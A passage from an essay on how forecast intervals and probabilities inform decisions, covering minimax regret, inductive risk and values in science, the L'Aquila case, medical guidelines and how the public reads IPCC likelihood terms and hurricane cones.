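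Players who received correct advice but no probability did not do significantly better overall than players who saw only the temperature. In a second experiment, some players received an explanation of how the computer calculated its advice, and others of why following it would pay in the long run. Neither explanation improved their results. In a third experiment, players who received both advice and a probability had expected costs of $1,034 or $1,054 a night, depending on how the probability was expressed, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. No group received the probability without advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice helped.

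These results are good evidence that ordinary people can use a probability to make a repeated decision with clear costs, but weaker evidence that they can use one to decide whether to evacuate before a flood. The players were mostly young students who made the same choice 120 times for small stakes and saw the result each time, whereas a family may face the evacuation decision only once. LeClerc also cites an experiment in which Zimbabwean farmers chose between maize and millet, then spun a wheel to see whether the year would be wet or dry. The farmers had little or no formal training in mathematics, but their choices improved over several rounds. The benefit is therefore less likely to be limited to students, although the farmers were also playing a game with repeated feedback.

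Uncertainty can also make people wait. Van der Bles and colleagues describe an experiment in which students imagined being able to buy a holiday package. Those who did not yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew the result, and were willing to pay a small sum to postpone the decision. Waiting is sensible if better information will arrive soon and delay would do little harm. But when a river is rising near a town, a forecast range could be harmful if it encouraged officials to wait for a narrower one.

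### Deciding with bounds alone

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, which scientists cannot always supply. They may only be able to give bounds on it, which Manski derives from the data and the assumptions he finds credible. A decision-maker can still use these bounds.

Suppose treatment A is known to succeed in 60% of cases, while the evidence about treatment B shows only that it succeeds in 50% to 80%. One decision rule, maximin, chooses the option with the best worst case. It picks A here, because B's success rate could be as low as 50%.

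Another approach is to minimise the largest possible regret. Regret is the gap between the result of the chosen treatment and the best result available.

| | If B succeeds in 50% of cases | If B succeeds in 80% of cases | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A (60%) | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Choose B | 10 points | 0 points | 10 points |

Choosing A could mean giving up as many as 20 successes in every 100 patients, compared with 10 for B, so B is the minimax-regret choice. More generally, if B's success rate lies between L and U, the largest regret is U − 60 for A and 60 − L for B. B has the smaller maximum regret when U − 60 is greater than 60 − L, that is, when the midpoint of the range is above 60, and here it is 65.

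Manski prefers minimax regret to the usual practice in medicine, where a new treatment replaces the old one only if a trial rejects the hypothesis that they are equally good. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is. Manski objects that the theory doesn't justify these figures, and that they don't depend on how much patients would lose from each mistake. Minimax regret doesn't favor the standard treatment, whereas a panel that waited for proof would keep A if A were the standard here, since B might be worse.

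A health service with many patients can do better still by splitting them between the two treatments. If it gives B to two-thirds of them and A to the rest, its largest average regret falls to 6.7 points. If B succeeds in 80% of cases, the third who receive A lose 20 points each, and if B succeeds in 50%, the two-thirds who receive B lose 10 points each, so the average regret is the same either way. The service would also learn which treatment works better, though it would knowingly give some patients the inferior one.

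A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose A succeeds in 60% of cases whichever of two strains of a disease is spreading, while B succeeds in 50% of cases of the first strain and 80% of the second. A new treatment, C, succeeds in 75% of cases of the first strain but never works against the second. The largest regret is now 20 points for A, 25 for B and 80 for C. The rule switches from B to A, although neither has changed and C is clearly the riskiest choice. Maximin still picks A, but its fault is that it would do so even if B's range were 59% to 99%.

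Reasonable people given the same bounds could therefore choose differently. But a doctor who saw only a single estimate for B, such as 65%, would not know there was a choice between caution and a possible gain.

### Recht's doubt that intervals change decisions

Recht thinks that, outside forecasting contests, it is "unclear how reporting an interval changes policy decisions". He accepts that knowing the chance of rain can help people decide whether to take an umbrella, but he does not see what a government should do differently once it has a range for growth.

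In many decisions, the same action is best at every value in the range, so the range cannot change a sensible person's choice. A member of Congress who would have voted for the American Health Care Act whether it saved $150 billion or $500 billion had no use for a range between those figures. When the range is given by bounds, this reasoning holds without exception as long as the assumptions behind the bounds are true.

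A 90% interval needs more care because outcomes outside it can matter too. Suppose Alder's levee were 55 feet high, above the interval of 44 to 54 feet. The chance of overtopping would still be about 2%, which is too small to justify spending $20 million to save $100 million. But a nuclear power station behind the same levee might have a cost-loss ratio of 1 in 1,000, so its managers should act even though the whole interval is below the top of the levee.

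An interval also makes no difference when the harm from an error grows with the square of its size and is the same in either direction. The best plan is then to aim at the average forecast, however uncertain it is. Economists call this certainty equivalence, and it may be why error bars on growth seem useless to Recht. A government could safely ignore those error bars if its only task were to match its plans to expected growth and its errors caused harm of this kind.

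Suppose a state expects $50 billion in revenue and must fix its spending in advance. Planning to spend too little leaves some money unused for a year, while planning to spend too much forces the state to close schools or clinics midyear, which its officials consider four times as harmful per dollar. Planning to spend one more dollar is worthwhile only if the chance that revenue will cover it is more than four times the chance that it won't. The state should therefore plan for a level of revenue that has a 20% chance of proving too high.

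Suppose a state forecasts revenue of $50 billion and wants to limit spending to a level that revenue has an 80% chance of reaching. If its forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2 billion, that level is $48.3 billion. If the standard deviation is $4 billion, the level is $46.6 billion, so the state should hold back an extra $1.7 billion even though the forecast is the same. An interval for economic growth would help the state work out how much to hold back, because revenue depends partly on growth.

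Someone making a yes-or-no decision from the single number must choose differently with the interval when the number is on one side of the threshold but the cost-loss rule favours the action suited to the other side. Alder was in this position. The interval can also keep people from protecting themselves unnecessarily. If the forecast were 52 feet, above the levee, the chance of overtopping would be about 63%, and a town with a cost-loss ratio of 0.7 should still leave its levee alone.

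This answers Recht's doubt in principle, but he could reply that real officials seldom reason this way. Evidence from the Red River partly supports him. By March 2009 the National Weather Service was giving probabilities, and MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo. Two weeks later the forecast was 39 to 41 feet, and then "as much as 43 feet". According to MPR News' *In flood zone, predicting the Red is risky business* (2009), the last figure sent officials scrambling to build up their dikes. They acted on the upper end of the forecast, but they might have done the same if the forecasters had given 43 feet as a single prediction.

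A range can also help people plan for failure, as Recht would prefer. Grand Forks could have planned which neighbourhoods to give up at 54 feet only if someone had told the city that 54 feet was a realistic possibility. The range would not have supplied the plan or covered failures that nobody had thought of.

*Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* recommends that scientists work out which uncertainties matter to a decision and which options hold up despite them. Scientists advising one ministry on one decision can practically do this, and can leave out a range that would make no difference. But a public forecast reaches thousands of people whose costs and losses the forecaster does not know, so the forecaster cannot tell who would benefit from a range. The same range may be useless to Birch and worth $5 million to Alder.

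## Where the prediction ends and the recommendation begins

A forecaster can say that a river has a 90% chance of cresting between 44 and 54 feet. That kind of interval can't be applied to "leave now", because an order isn't a quantity. Officials could give the chance that an evacuation will prove unnecessary, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they should order one. If evacuating a town costs 20% of the loss it would prevent in a flood (a cost-loss ratio of 0.2), officials should order it when the chance of a flood is 25%, even though the evacuation will probably prove unnecessary.

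The uncertainty interval belongs to the predictions behind the advice. Often the most useful interval is for the difference in outcomes between following the advice and ignoring it, since that is the choice people face. A 70-year-old deciding whether to get a flu vaccine needs a range for how much it would lower her own risk of hospital admission, rather than a range for next winter's total flu admissions.

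Scientists and officials seem to have separate jobs here. Scientists supply the uncertainty range, and officials or the public decide what to do about it. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can supply that range without judging how bad the outcomes would be.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't:

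1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.

Therefore, scientists make value judgements as scientists, not only as citizens or parents. Rudner illustrated the last premise with two factory tests. A manufacturer should be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

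A little algebra shows how the harm sets the standard. Suppose that accepting a false hypothesis does harm F, rejecting a true one does harm M, and the hypothesis has probability p. Accepting it costs (1 − p)F on average and rejecting it costs pM, so accepting is better when

p > F / (F + M)

If selling a poisonous batch of a drug is 999 times as bad as scrapping a good one, the company needs to be 99.9% sure that the batch is safe before selling it. If selling bad buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, being 80% sure that the buckles are good is enough. Laboratory tests can't measure how bad these mistakes are unless somebody first decides how much each kind of harm matters.

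Rudner analysed what accepting a hypothesis involves, and left it to psychologists and sociologists to find out what scientists actually think about when they do it. A researcher who uses the customary 5% significance level may never consider the harm an error could do. Rudner argued that she has still settled how much risk of error to run, and he thought it worse to do this without noticing than to do it knowingly.

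Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people decide what to do. In his example, a doctor wants to inoculate a child and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey with the same batch of polio vaccine, which might contain active virus.

Using invented numbers, suppose tests give a 99.5% chance that the batch is safe. The vet needs at least 99% and the doctor needs at least 99.99%. If the scientist declares the batch safe, she misleads the doctor, and if she rejects it, she misleads the vet. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone would waste vaccine that is good enough for monkeys. But if she reports 99.5%, both can decide correctly.

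A public forecaster is in the same position as the scientist but has thousands of readers instead of two, so Jeffrey's argument also supports publishing intervals.

Rudner's own paper had already answered the proposal that scientists report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.5%. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counted this objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account didn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

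Jeffrey seems right about private belief. A gambler can be 80% confident in a horse without first accepting some further proposition about her confidence. But before publishing a figure, an agency has to decide whether its analysis is good enough to release or whether to wait for another test, and waiting can do harm. Rudner's argument applies to that decision, though usually much less depends on it than on the decision to call a vaccine "safe". If the vaccine's true figure were 99.3%, the doctor and the vet would both decide as before, while the word "safe" would have led one of them to the wrong decision.

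### Judgements hidden in the data

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that this risk arises well before anyone reports a result, when scientists choose methods, read data and interpret results.

Her main example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they dosed rats with dioxin for two years and looked for tumours. Regulators relied on it heavily. But pathologists found it hard to tell from slides of the rats' livers which growths were cancerous. A pathologist re-read the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980, and a team of seven re-read them for the paper industry in 1990. Their counts differed from the original and from each other. The seven couldn't agree among themselves,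 so they voted and treated four or more votes as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review.

A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, which may expose the public to more of it, while counting every one as cancer may burden industry with needless regulation. Douglas thinks pathologists ought to weigh these harms when a slide is ambiguous. Researchers usually guard against bias by hiding which animals received the chemical, but that didn't fully work here because the two highest doses had left visible liver damage, and most of the doubtful growths were in those animals.

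A confidence interval calculated from the tumour counts takes the pathologists' decisions as given. An agency could report that interval honestly and still unknowingly pass on someone's view of whether it is worse to count a tumour that isn't there or to miss a real one.

The study also left open whether dioxin has a safe dose. At the lowest dose, the rats had no significant increase in tumours. This could mean that dioxin does no harm below some threshold, or that the study was too small to detect the harm, since it had only about 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose caused cancer in one extra rat in a hundred, there was about a 60% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) that it would cause no cancers in a group of 50. Toxicologists who assume a threshold and those who assume that the risk falls steadily to zero as the dose does can therefore recommend very different limits from the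 same data.

### Hedged claims and fixed scales

One remedy, which Betz (2013) recommends in *In defence of the value free ideal*, is to publish the results under each reading. Scientists studying dioxin could give a range for the tumour counts, run both models and try several significance levels. They could also make their claims conditional, for example "if there is no safe threshold, this limit would allow so many cancers". Betz thinks scientists can hedge a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt, and then no longer need to weigh the harm of being wrong. He wants this partly because he thinks elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should set a society's goals.

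Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't insist on probabilities. Manski's bounds are also hedged claims in this sense. Manski argues that a government can combine them with a rule such as minimax regret to choose a policy without accepting any one of the theories that fit the data.

A scientist who hedges enough to be safe may say nothing useful. A forecast that the San Juan River would crest between 5 and 40 feet would have been beyond reasonable doubt, but it would have helped nobody in Pagosa Springs. Someone has to decide how much risk of error to accept for a more informative prediction. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) holds that no formal method can resolve trade-offs like this.

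A calibrated interval partly avoids this difficulty. A forecaster who gives a 90% range of 15 to 18 feet for a river's crest is claiming that about 90% of her ranges contain the actual crest, not that this one will. A few hundred past forecasts can make that claim very secure, even when the range is narrow. Betz's strategy therefore works best for forecasts with a long record. Without one, the scientist has to widen the claim or risk being wrong.

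*The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (Steele, 2012) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, since they must fit their beliefs into a form that others can use. On the official scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" starts at 66%, where "about as likely as not" ends. Consider an adviser who puts the chance of more frequent droughts in some region at 60% to 75%. If she writes "likely", a city may build a reservoir it doesn't need, and if she writes "about as likely as not", it may run short of water. To choose between the phrases, she needs some view about which mistake is worse.

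She could avoid most of the problem by writing "60% to 75%". Any scale requires some rounding, but the effect shrinks as the scale gets finer. Steele's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer numbers to official phrases, but a weaker reason to think that scientists can't leave value judgments to others.

Exact numbers can mislead too. Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* points out that climate scientists don't know enough to justify a probability of 0.38 instead of 0.37. It discusses a 2009 report of projections that told users to rely on the probabilities between the 10% and 90% levels but not outside them. The report also acknowledged that the probabilities left out some significant sources of uncertainty. Parker worries that experts sometimes publish estimates they wouldn't fully stand behind.

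She contrasts this with the IPCC's approach in 2007. For each path of future emissions, its experts averaged the models' projections and gave a range from 40% below the average to 60% above it. An average of 3°C would give a range of 1.8°C to 4.8°C. The experts called these ranges only "likely", although the ranges were often wider than those to which individual studies had assigned a 90% probability. The experts had allowed for things that the models left out.

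Parker thinks such rough estimates also depend less on the modellers' values. If a team had represented clouds differently, an exact probability would change, but a broad "likely" range would probably stay the same. She adds that many modelling choices have practical causes, such as which computer code a team already had. Values may still influence the decision to publish a rough estimate, because someone must judge that it is accurate enough, but at that stage they have fewer ways to affect the estimate itself.

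### Judgements that calibration leaves open

For events that recur, calibrated intervals do most of what Jeffrey proposed. A record of outcomes also guards against the hidden judgements that Douglas described. If a forecaster raises all her flood forecasts because she is afraid of people drowning, too many rivers will crest below her ranges, and anyone who checks will notice, even without knowing her motives. The dioxin study had no such check because no later event revealed how many of the growths were cancers.

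Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has to choose which outcome to predict. One programme might save 1,000 people who would then live another five years, and another might save 100 children who would live another 70. The first saves ten times as many lives, but the second saves more years of life (7,000 compared with 5,000). An agency could publish calibrated ranges for deaths or for years of life, and its choice would favour one of the programmes.

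The probability level also matters. Alder's forecast of 49 feet had a 90% range of 44 to 54 feet, and the upper end is well above the town's 51-foot levee. The forecast's 50% range is 47 to 51 feet, which only reaches the top of the levee. Both ranges are calibrated, but a hurried mayor who saw only the 50% range might be reassured. The forecaster can avoid most of this problem by giving ranges at more than one probability level, or by giving the chance that the water will rise above 51 feet.

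Choosing a model is harder to hand over. Two methods may have equally good records and give different ranges for tonight, or there may be too few past cases to tell which is better. If a forecaster then picks the more alarming method because a missed flood would be worse than a false alarm, she is doing what Rudner described. She can at least publish both ranges.

Some of these choices threaten the neutrality of the figures more than others. Officials can ask for years of life instead of deaths, and the scientists can calculate them without distorting the evidence. Preferring the alarming model changes what people are told about the river itself, so it needs much more justification.

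### Certainty of evidence and strength of advice

Many medical guideline panels already separate prediction from advice by giving the evidence a GRADE certainty rating and labeling each recommendation "strong" or "conditional". A strong recommendation means that nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment, while a conditional one means that many would want it but a fair number would reasonably refuse.

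Panels base the strength of a recommendation on the certainty of the evidence, the size of the benefits and harms, how patients value them, and the cost. Even excellent evidence can therefore support only a conditional recommendation. Suppose large trials leave no doubt that a pill lowers the yearly risk of a stroke from 2% to 1.5% and makes a third of patients feel sick. A tighter interval wouldn't help a patient decide whether a 1 in 200 chance of avoiding a stroke is worth a year of nausea.

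Strong advice based on weak evidence can also be reasonable. In 2006, a World Health Organization panel strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for patients with H5N1 bird flu, although it rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. No trial had tested the drug on people with H5N1. The panel explained that it put a high value on preventing deaths from such a lethal disease, and a relatively low value on avoiding side effects, drug resistance and cost.

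To see why this made sense, suppose half of all patients die, and there is only a 10% chance that the drug works. If it does work, it cuts the death rate from 50% to 40%. Treating everyone would still save one patient in a hundred on average, which most people would think worth some nausea. Because the panel stated its values, a doctor who worried more about resistance could see exactly where she disagreed.

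GRADE's developers advise panels to make strong recommendations on weak evidence only in a few circumstances, such as life-threatening illness or a possible catastrophe. Paul Alexander and colleagues examined WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 and found that 160 of 289 strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. In a later analysis, they judged that only about one in six of the 160 fitted the permitted exceptions. Some of the others were not mistakes, because they were statements of ordinary good practice that needed no grade.

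A strong recommendation based on weak evidence can keep that evidence weak, because doctors may hesitate to run a trial in which half the patients go without the recommended treatment. Readers may also think "strong" describes the evidence, so panels should put the certainty rating beside the recommendation, not in an appendix.

### Paracetamol in pregnancy

On 22 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to doctors asking them to consider minimising the use of paracetamol (acetaminophen, often sold in the US as Tylenol) for routine low-grade fevers in pregnancy, because of a possible link with autism. The FDA acknowledged in the letter that nobody had established that the drug causes autism, but it gave no figure for how large the risk might be. At a press conference the same day, President Trump told pregnant women not to take Tylenol.

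One of the largest studies of paracetamol use in pregnancy and autism, which Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues published in 2024, followed about 2.5 million children born in Sweden. The rate of autism diagnoses was 5% higher among children whose mothers had a record of using paracetamol in pregnancy, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 8%. Among the other children, about 133 in 10,000 had a diagnosis by age ten. A 5% increase would add roughly 7 cases per 10,000, with an interval of about 3 to 11.

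Women who take paracetamol differ from those who don't in their illnesses and perhaps in their genes, so the researchers also compared siblings whose mother had used the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. Among these siblings, the rate was 2% lower with paracetamol, with an interval from 7% lower to 4% higher. This is about 3 fewer cases per 10,000, with an interval from 9 fewer to 5 more. Whether the interval includes zero depends on the choice of model.

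Neither interval allows for errors in the records. Only about 7.5% of the mothers had a record of using paracetamol, while surveys in other countries suggest that around half of pregnant women take it. Many of the children recorded as unexposed had probably been exposed, which could hide a real effect. Because the evidence is observational, a GRADE panel would normally start by rating its certainty as low.

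A pregnant woman has to weigh the small and doubtful risk of autism from paracetamol against the harm of leaving her pain or fever untreated. High fever early in pregnancy is itself associated with birth defects. The usual alternatives are worse, and the FDA's letter called paracetamol the safest over-the-counter option. People also disagree about whether, and how far, autism is a harm, a question of values that no study can settle.

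A pregnant woman with a slight fever and little discomfort might reasonably go without paracetamol. If her fever is high, she might reasonably take it even if the true risk were at the top of the more worrying interval, about 1 extra case in 900. The day after the FDA's letter, the European Medicines Agency said that women could continue to use paracetamol in pregnancy when they needed it, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time. In practice, the two agencies' instructions were fairly close, and both were far from the president's. A patient who had been given the intervals could have seen that the agencies disagreed mainly about how much weight to give an unproven risk.

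### Reassurance in L'Aquila

In early 2009, a long series of small tremors alarmed people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a technician named Giampaolo Giuliani claimed he could predict a large earthquake. On 31 March, the government's expert commission on major risks met in the city. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 309 people.

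The experts were right that nobody can use a series of tremors to predict a large earthquake, but that didn't mean there was no danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a large earthquake in any week is normally 1 in 100,000 and that the tremors had raised it to 1 in 1,000. A large earthquake would still have been very unlikely, but a hundred times more likely than usual.

Evacuating a whole city on a 1 in 1,000 chance would be hard to justify, but a family in an old stone house can spend a night in the car with little trouble, and it might save their lives. Some people in L'Aquila habitually went outdoors after a strong tremor, and relatives of the dead testified that the official reassurance had persuaded them to stay inside. An official who says there is "no danger" applies one standard to everybody and so makes the family's decision for them, as Jeffrey's scientist would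 have done for the doctor and the vet.

In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. They were accused of misleading the public with their advice, according to *Distributing epistemic and practical risks*, a comparative study of how experts communicate about earthquakes. Many people instead remember the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted all six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

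The commission probably couldn't have given a well-calibrated probability, since large earthquakes are too rare in any one place to provide much of a record. It could still have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that people in weak buildings should consider sleeping elsewhere after a strong tremor.

### Two climate reports and the missing trade-off

A scientific panel can also leave out part of what a decision requires. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski 2026) makes this complaint about two American reports from 2025. Both appeared while the EPA was proposing to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the legal basis for federal climate regulation until early 2026. The Department of Energy released the first in July, written by five scientists known as contrarians. The National Academies published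 the second in September, written by a committee of sixteen researchers.

The National Academies committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. Manski objects that the committee described the harm of climate change almost entirely in words and didn't discuss the cost of cutting emissions, so an official who accepted the whole report still couldn't work out how strict a regulation should be. That is true, but the committee set out to answer a narrower question, whether emissions endanger people. It could answer that without recommending a policy, but the answer doesn't settle how much to spend.

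The Department of Energy report said more about costs and gave more figures for uncertainty, and Manski gives it some credit for this. Its thresholds depend on equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to the report, no emission controls are economically justified if sensitivity is below 2.0°C, while immediate and aggressive controls become more imperative if it is above 4.5°C.

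These limits depend on how much people today should sacrifice for people in the future, even though they are stated in physical terms. Economists express this with a discount rate, which reduces the weight of later costs and benefits. At 5% a year, preventing $1 trillion of damage a century from now is worth about $7.6 billion today. At 1.5%, it is worth about $226 billion, or 30 times as much. With the lower rate, the benefits of emission cuts would exceed their costs at a lower climate sensitivity, even with no new evidence about the climate.

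The choice of probability level matters here too. In 2021 the IPCC judged it "likely" that the sensitivity is between 2.5°C and 4°C, and "very likely" that it is between 2°C and 5°C. The first range lies between the Department's two limits. The second extends past 4.5°C, where the Department saw a stronger case for immediate controls, so an adviser who gave a minister only the first range would have left out the possibility that matters most to the decision.

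The Department's report also argued against regulating vehicle emissions, on the grounds that American action alone would have an undetectably small effect on the climate. Manski points out that mainstream researchers have long recognised this difficulty and concluded that countries should act together. Both sides roughly agree on the prediction of what one country can achieve alone but draw opposite recommendations from it.

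Manski is less persuasive when he treats the two reports as failing in the same way. He sees signs of advocacy both in the Department's choice of five contrarians and in the National Academies' choice of none. Those choices would be equally suspect only if the evidence for the two positions were about equally good, and he doesn't try to show that it is.

Manski's alternative is to put the costs and benefits into one model. With Stephen DeCanio and Alan Sanstad, he earlier looked for the climate policy with the smallest maximum regret across several climate models and a range of discount rates, without deciding which model or rate was correct. Using a range avoids hiding a moral choice inside a single forecast. But a discount rate is partly a moral position, and no future observation will prove either side wrong about it. Their calculation also measured welfare by total world output, so a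 dollar lost by a poor farmer counted the same as a dollar lost by a millionaire. Manski acknowledges this limitation, and correcting it would require another value judgement about how much more the farmer's dollar should count.

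## Whether non-specialists understand intervals

An interval can improve a decision only if the person deciding reads it roughly as the forecaster meant it. The argument's fourth premise is that non-specialists can do this. Asking people to define an interval is a poor test of that, because professionals fail it too. In 2014 Rink Hoekstra and colleagues showed 120 researchers six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, including the claim that the true average has a 95% chance of lying inside it. Only about 3% of the researchers rejected all six. A better test is to ask people what they expect to happen, or what they would do, after seeing the forecast.

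### The climate panel's two scales

Many official bodies express probabilities in words, which seem easier to understand than numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

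The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent this by defining its words. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, defined seven terms. An outcome is "likely" if its probability is at least 66%, "very likely" if it is at least 90%, and "virtually certain" if it is at least 99%. At the other end of the scale, "unlikely" means a chance of no more than 33%, "very unlikely" no more than 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%. Anything between 33% and 66% is "about as likely as not".

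The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is officially "likely" as well as "very likely". Someone who hears "likely" will reasonably assume that the scientists would have used a stronger term if they could, so they will guess a chance well below 97%.

The panel has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging how good and how consistent the evidence is. Likelihood therefore expresses direct uncertainty, and confidence expresses indirect uncertainty. The guidance warns authors that confidence is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance.

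Under the guidance, authors should also have high or very high confidence in a likelihood if they give it without a confidence level, but a newspaper reader who sees only "likely" cannot know that.

The definitions help the people who draft and negotiate the reports more than they help outsiders. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a history of the panel's language, people often feel that the precision makes the reports harder to read. Governments approve each summary line by line, and in 2021 the Saudi delegation opposed the word "dominant" partly because the panel had not defined it.

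The panel's Seventh Assessment, now in preparation, appears to be using the same guidance. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for workshops that February, cites the 2010 note for confidence statements, although the panel has not endorsed the briefing. At an October 2025 meeting, IPCC leaders heard a call to discuss uncertainty language earlier in the writing process, but some of those present doubted that the three working groups could fully agree on it (IPCC, 2026). *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* proposes an updated framework for studies of how well climate policies have worked, because authors often base their confidence statements on judgement that others cannot retrace.

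### What people take the words to mean

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested how the public interprets the IPCC's likelihood terms. In a 2009 experiment, Americans read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities that the terms were meant to convey. Their estimates differed substantially from the official meanings, even when they had the official table. In a larger 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, people generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended.

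Such readings can be expensive. Alder, the invented town that should raise its levee when the chance of a flood is above 20%, might hear that a flood is "very unlikely". The term officially means a chance of at most 10%, so the town should not raise the levee. A mayor who takes it to mean a 25% chance would spend $20 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $10 million.

When Budescu's group put the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", people gave estimates closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between the terms. This held across the countries and languages studied. Since access to a table had not been enough, the numbers should appear next to the words, not in an appendix. In its own guidance, the panel goes further and prefers that authors with enough information give only a probability range, such as 90–95%.

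Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, found that many scientists writing for the panel did not use its definitions either. In a 2018 survey, the researchers asked these scientists what range of probabilities best represented "likely" and "very unlikely" when each came with "high confidence" or "medium confidence".

| Description | Experts' ranges that fell within the official one |
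|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This scoring was strict. An expert who gave 65% to 85% for "likely" missed by one percentage point and was counted as wrong, although the boundaries are "fuzzy" according to the guidance. But some errors were larger. The experts answered eight such questions, and 29% of those who worked in a single discipline got all eight wrong.

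Adding "medium confidence" moved the experts' answers towards 50%, so many seem to have merged the likelihood and confidence scales. This can be reasonable, because if someone tells you that an accident is very unlikely but that the evidence is only moderately good, you might allow for a higher chance. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, interviewed IPCC authors and found persistent confusion about how the scales relate. Kause and colleagues report that some of those authors treated the two as interchangeable, while others took confidence as a judgement on the quality of the likelihood estimate.

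Experts' use of the guidance also varied by field. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists. Earth scientists were more likely than social scientists to give ranges that matched the official ones. One participant complained that research on choices and values was being "shoehorned" into the panel's language. A minister who reads chapters from several fields may therefore find the same phrase used with different meanings.

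### Numbers without a clear subject

Numbers remove the doubt about what "likely" means, but people can still misunderstand a number if they aren't told what it refers to. In a study published in 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. The correct answer is that it rains on about 30% of days with such a forecast. Most people in New York chose this answer, but in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day.

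Temperature ranges cause a similar mistake. A forecaster might expect tonight's low to be 35°F, with an 80% interval of 31 to 39. In experiments that Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn published in 2013, about a third of the people who were shown such an interval as a picture mistook its top for the daytime high and its bottom for the night-time low. A key explaining the picture did not prevent the error, but people who read the interval as text made it much less often.

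It is natural to mistake a temperature interval for a high and a low, because weather reports have always given both. The mistake is serious because people who make it think the forecaster has made two exact predictions, so they see no uncertainty at all. A sentence such as "tonight's low will probably be about 35°F, but it could be anywhere from 31 to 39" is hard to misread this way.

People can also misjudge which values inside a range are most likely. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues reported in 2015 that many laypeople thought every value in a range was about equally likely. This is wrong when a forecast's errors follow a bell curve, but it often does little harm. Alder's forecast of 49 feet had a 90% interval of 44 to 54 feet. A mayor who treated every height in that range as equally likely, and ignored everything outside it, would put the chance of water topping the 51-foot levee at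 30%. The correct figure is about 25%, and both are above the town's 20% threshold.

### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center publishes perhaps the best-known picture of a range. For each of several times over the next five days, it draws a circle around the expected position of the storm's centre. The circle is just large enough to have contained two-thirds of the Center's errors over the previous five years. Joining the circles produces a cone, which widens because forecasters make larger errors about later positions.

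This is a sensible way to build a range from a record, but the picture doesn't show that the centre has about a 1 in 3 chance of lying outside the circle at any given time. It also doesn't show that wind, rain and flooding can reach well beyond the cone, which covers only the centre's position.

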